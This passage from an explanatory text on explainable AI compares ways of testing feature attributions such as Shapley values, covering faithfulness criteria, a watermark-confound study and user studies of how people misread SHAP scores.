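A does better on the deletion test, because the output falls as soon as we remove the column that the program uses. B does better on the retraining test, because only B removes both income columns before education. Conditional Shapley values (1.1 for each income column and 0.8 for education) satisfy the retraining test, but they are equal for the two income columns, so we can't use them to find which one the program uses. Marginal values (3 for income and 0 for the others) identify that column but are the same for the copy and education.

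Like LOCO, retraining rewards the information that a feature adds to the others, so the noise sensor from the suppressor example would do well.

#### Disagreements between tests of a fixed model

Tests can disagree even if they all leave the model alone. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. "Faithfulness" is the usual name for how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. One of the tests, infidelity, changes the input by a random amount I and checks whether the scores φ predict the change in output:

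$$\text{infidelity} = E\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_j \phi_j I_j - \bigl[f(x) - f(x - I)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Lower infidelity is better, because it means the scores predict changes in the output more accurately. Consider a loan applicant with an income of 2, whose marginal Shapley value for income is 6. If we lower the income by 1, the output falls by 3, but the infidelity formula multiplies that change in income by the score and predicts a fall of 6. Using the slope, 3, as the score would give an infidelity of zero. The test therefore penalises the Shapley value for not being a slope, even though it is a correct share of the credit.

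The other two tests evaluate a selected set of features. *Sufficiency* measures how much of the output disappears when we keep only that set, and *comprehensiveness* measures how much disappears when we delete it. Suppose a model gives 60 points if either a payslip or a tax return shows a good income, and 40 more for savings. An applicant has all three and scores 100. Keeping only the payslip lowers the score by 40 points and keeping only the savings lowers it by 60, so the payslip is the better explanation by sufficiency. Deleting the payslip doesn't change the score, because the tax return remains, but deleting the savings lowers it by 40 points, so savings are the better explanation by comprehensiveness.

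Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until we choose what the explanation claims, which comparisons are relevant to that claim and how to combine them. They apply this to US credit law, which requires lenders to state their principal reasons for refusing an application. They examine one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons with Shapley values, and find that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open.

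One of those choices is what to put in place of a removed feature. Setting our applicant's income to the population mean lowers the output, but setting it to the mean among approved applicants raises it. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods under deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to this replacement value, or baseline. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that a test can also unfairly penalise some methods if their scores lead it to remove different amounts of information, and proposes a correction for the expected information loss.

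*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) builds an attribution method around the test by optimising rankings directly for the insertion and deletion curves. This is reasonable if we want exactly what those curves measure, but if we want something else, a high score on them is weak evidence that the method provides it, because the method was designed to score well.

Agreement between attribution methods isn't a safe substitute for an experimental test. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored pieces of information extracted from inside a neural network rather than the network's inputs. In one part of the network, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third method had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but they corresponded poorly with the effects measured by intervening on the network.

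### Synthetic data with a known answer

If we generate the data ourselves, we know which features are associated with the target. In 2021, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* built a benchmark this way from 8 × 8-pixel images. The signal distinguishing the two classes appeared in the upper left and lower left. A distractor, which had nothing to do with the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right. A good classifier uses the upper right to subtract the distractor from the upper left, so the upper-right pixels are suppressors. In the benchmark, a pixel counts as important only if it contains the signal.

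With a strong signal, the methods based on covariance between pixels and output scored close to 1, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. Permutation importance assigned much less importance to the lower left, which contained only signal, than to the upper right, which contained only the distractor.

This is a serious failure if the scores are read as measures of association, but the same scores can be correct as measures of effect on the model, because the classifiers did use the upper-right pixels. *Scrutinizing XAI* acknowledges the distinction and defines a separate set of features that influence the model. The covariance method was also bound to do well because, given enough data, it recovers the signal pattern that the benchmark uses as ground truth. The benchmark is useful evidence about which methods will mislead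 a reader looking for associations, but it can't show that readers should look for associations.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmarks with a fixed answer key commonly assume that an accurate model relies on the intended features, which accuracy alone doesn't guarantee. If attribution scores are read as causal effects, two models that rely on different pixels should get different scores, but the benchmark uses the same answer key for both.

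### The watermark study

In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark and colleagues trained models on different data and compared the models' attributions for the same images, so they didn't need a fixed answer key. The study was prompted by a well-known case in which a heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in one class, so many people took the heatmap as proof that attribution can show what a model has learned.

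Clark and colleagues used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three versions of a dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped predict the class. In the balanced version, half of each class had it. In the third, no picture did. They trained neural networks on each version and explained the networks' outputs for test pictures with and without the watermark. They used five methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs.

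They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. To measure attribution, they took the absolute value of every pixel's score and divided the average over the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture. A ratio of 2 means that these pixels got twice the average importance. The last column gives this ratio for Integrated Gradients on watermarked pictures:

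| Training data | AUROC, confounded test | AUROC, balanced test | AUROC, no watermarks | Attribution ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.8–1.9 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.6–1.7 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 2.3–2.4 |

The confounded models relied on the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it was no longer informative. But the attributions hardly reflected this reliance. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while the type of training (confounded or balanced) explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark's importance was highest for the models trained without any watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model, also highlighted the watermark.

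A second experiment varied the lightness of 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. The confounded models' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data, but scores from most methods again varied with the lightness of the test picture rather than with the role lightness had played in training. Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution depends mainly on how salient a feature is in the picture, and that attributions can no longer validly be treated as primarily reflecting model behaviour.

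#### A defence of the effect reading

Someone who reads attributions as effects on the model can reply, first, that a feature can affect the output without being a clue to the class. A network trained without watermarks may respond erratically to them, and the networks trained this way did predict worse when watermarks appeared. The watermarks' high attributions in these networks may therefore be correct.

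The baseline explains another part of the result. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP multiply slopes by a pixel's distance from the baseline. The baseline here was black, so the watermark increased that distance by making pixels brighter. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code so that bright pixels had low numbers, the watermark lowered the ratio for Gradient SHAP with all the models, and for Integrated Gradients with the confounded and balanced models. They take this as further evidence that the methods respond to raw pixel values. A defender would reply that these scores are supposed to depend on the baseline, and that the picture without its watermark would have been a better baseline than black for a question about watermarks. The choice of baseline doesn't explain everything, because Deconvolution and one form of relevance propagation still highlighted the watermark after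 the reversal.

Averaging absolute values also ignores cancellation between pixels. If one watermark pixel contributes +5 to the output and another contributes −5, their joint effect is zero but their average absolute importance is 5. The balanced model could produce this pattern if it has learned to cancel out the watermark. Its AUROC was 0.89 with or without watermarks, which suggests that the watermarks had little overall effect on its outputs, even though watermark pixels got 1.6 to 1.7 times the average importance.

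A direct check would be to subtract each model's output for a picture without the watermark from its output for the same picture with it. Clark and colleagues had these pairs of pictures but reported only how accuracy and attributions changed, not how much the outputs did. For Integrated Gradients, the signed scores for a picture sum to the model's output minus its output for a black picture, so the difference between the sums for the two pictures is exactly the effect of adding the watermark. Taking absolute values and dividing by the average removes this information.

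The AUROC figures suggest that the watermark moved the confounded models' outputs more than the balanced models'. If so, the ratio is a poor measure of the watermark's overall effect, but the signed scores may still have tracked it. The study therefore doesn't refute the effect reading, but it does undermine a common way of using heatmaps, because the watermark would have appeared bright whether or not the model had learned to use it as a clue. This holds at least for the one type of network that Clark and colleagues tested, with each method's default settings.

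### Whether the choice of score helps analysts

Another approach is to give people different scores and see which ones help. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (April 2026), by researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, compared eight kinds of Shapley value in this way. Its 37 participants reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case they saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence and how clear the explanation was. The display format was the same for every kind of value, and only the numbers and the sentences generated from them differed.

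This table gives odds ratios for six of the eight. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no change from having no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average explanation:

| How missing features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| With the mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| From the population, together (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
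| From the population, each separately (joint-marginal) | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| From similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From a case with a different output (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. The odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times as high with conditional values as with no explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* warns that this could encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

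The accuracy result is imprecise. For conditional values, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.4, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible. The participants could also see the model's score, and their accuracy fell sharply when that score was wrong, so an explanation had limited room to help. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts.

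The clarity ratings varied more among the versions that measure a feature's effect on the model than between effect and association. The clearest version and the most confusing one, which fills in zeros, both measure effect. The two main rivals, marginal and conditional values, had almost the same clarity, at 1.18 and 1.23. The ratings therefore don't show that people need to know a feature's effect on the model.

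The task couldn't settle what a score means, because participants judged whether a case was risky, which is a question about the target. It didn't ask them what the model would do if a feature changed, or what the person in the file could do about the decision. The study left out causal Shapley values because they were too slow and required strong assumptions. Its counterfactual version still divides credit among features, so it doesn't identify the smallest change that would flip a decision. An explanation that doesn't help an analyst spot fraud may still help an applicant or an auditor.

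The study shows that deletion tests are a poor guide to what people find clear. Filling in zeros gave the best deletion result of the eight versions but the worst clarity rating. None of the standard measures of explanation quality that the researchers examined was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

### How people interpret the scores

People can misunderstand even a clear explanation, so we also need to know what they infer from it. Baer and colleagues tested whether people understand a model better when its heatmaps are more accurate. They showed 200 participants wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line's class depended on whether it contained a particular peak or valley, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap marked the location of this peak or valley with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% overlap. After 20 practice rounds with feedback,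 participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 new lines.

| Overlap with the true location | Correct predictions | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy fell clearly when overlap dropped from 85% to 70%, but the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even a perfect heatmap helped only some participants, and most couldn't describe the pattern that the AI used. By design, the peak or valley determined both the true class and the AI's answer, so importance to the model and association with the target were the same. The experiment therefore can't show which reading people adopt, but it does suggest that small gains on a correctness test may make no difference to users.

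In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. All nine could use SHAP scores to say which features had contributed most and in which direction. But four also thought a score's sign and size showed what would happen if the feature changed. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and the applicant should increase them. This would be bad advice if one of the features were the number of recent loan applications, because a high number could have produced the negative score and increasing it further could make the result worse.

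People made similar mistakes with other kinds of explanation. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in a counterfactual explanation were the most important ones for the original score. All nine judged importance from the shape or steepness of ICE curves, which show how the output changes as one feature varies. Seeing all three explanations together didn't reliably help, because people tended to pick a favourite and use it to answer every question.

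Experts make the first mistake too. According to Sarpong and Commey, some published papers have claimed that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. If that were true, another unit of income would add 6 points for the applicant with an income of 2, but it actually adds 3.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Some of the questions had no answer in the explanation, and the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". One group saw only the explanation and a brief note about it. The other two could first practise with a chatbot, which either just pointed out when an explanation couldn't answer their question or also showed them one that could. Here are the results for SHAP scores:

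| Condition | Correct on answerable questions | Recognised unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also gives a suitable explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

The chatbot wasn't available during the test, so people had to remember what they had learned. They also did better on the answerable questions, so they hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time.

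Across both chatbots and both kinds of explanation in the test, 77.5% of the questions people asked went beyond what the explanation on the screen could answer. The participants were in the position of an applicant. With SHAP scores, they most often asked what the applicant could change to get a better result, so many of them wanted to know the effect of a change.

The study also had to assume a reading of the scores to mark the answers. It treated "Which two factors had the biggest impact?" as answerable from SHAP scores, but the answer can depend on the version of SHAP, as it did for the loan applicant with an income of 0.2.
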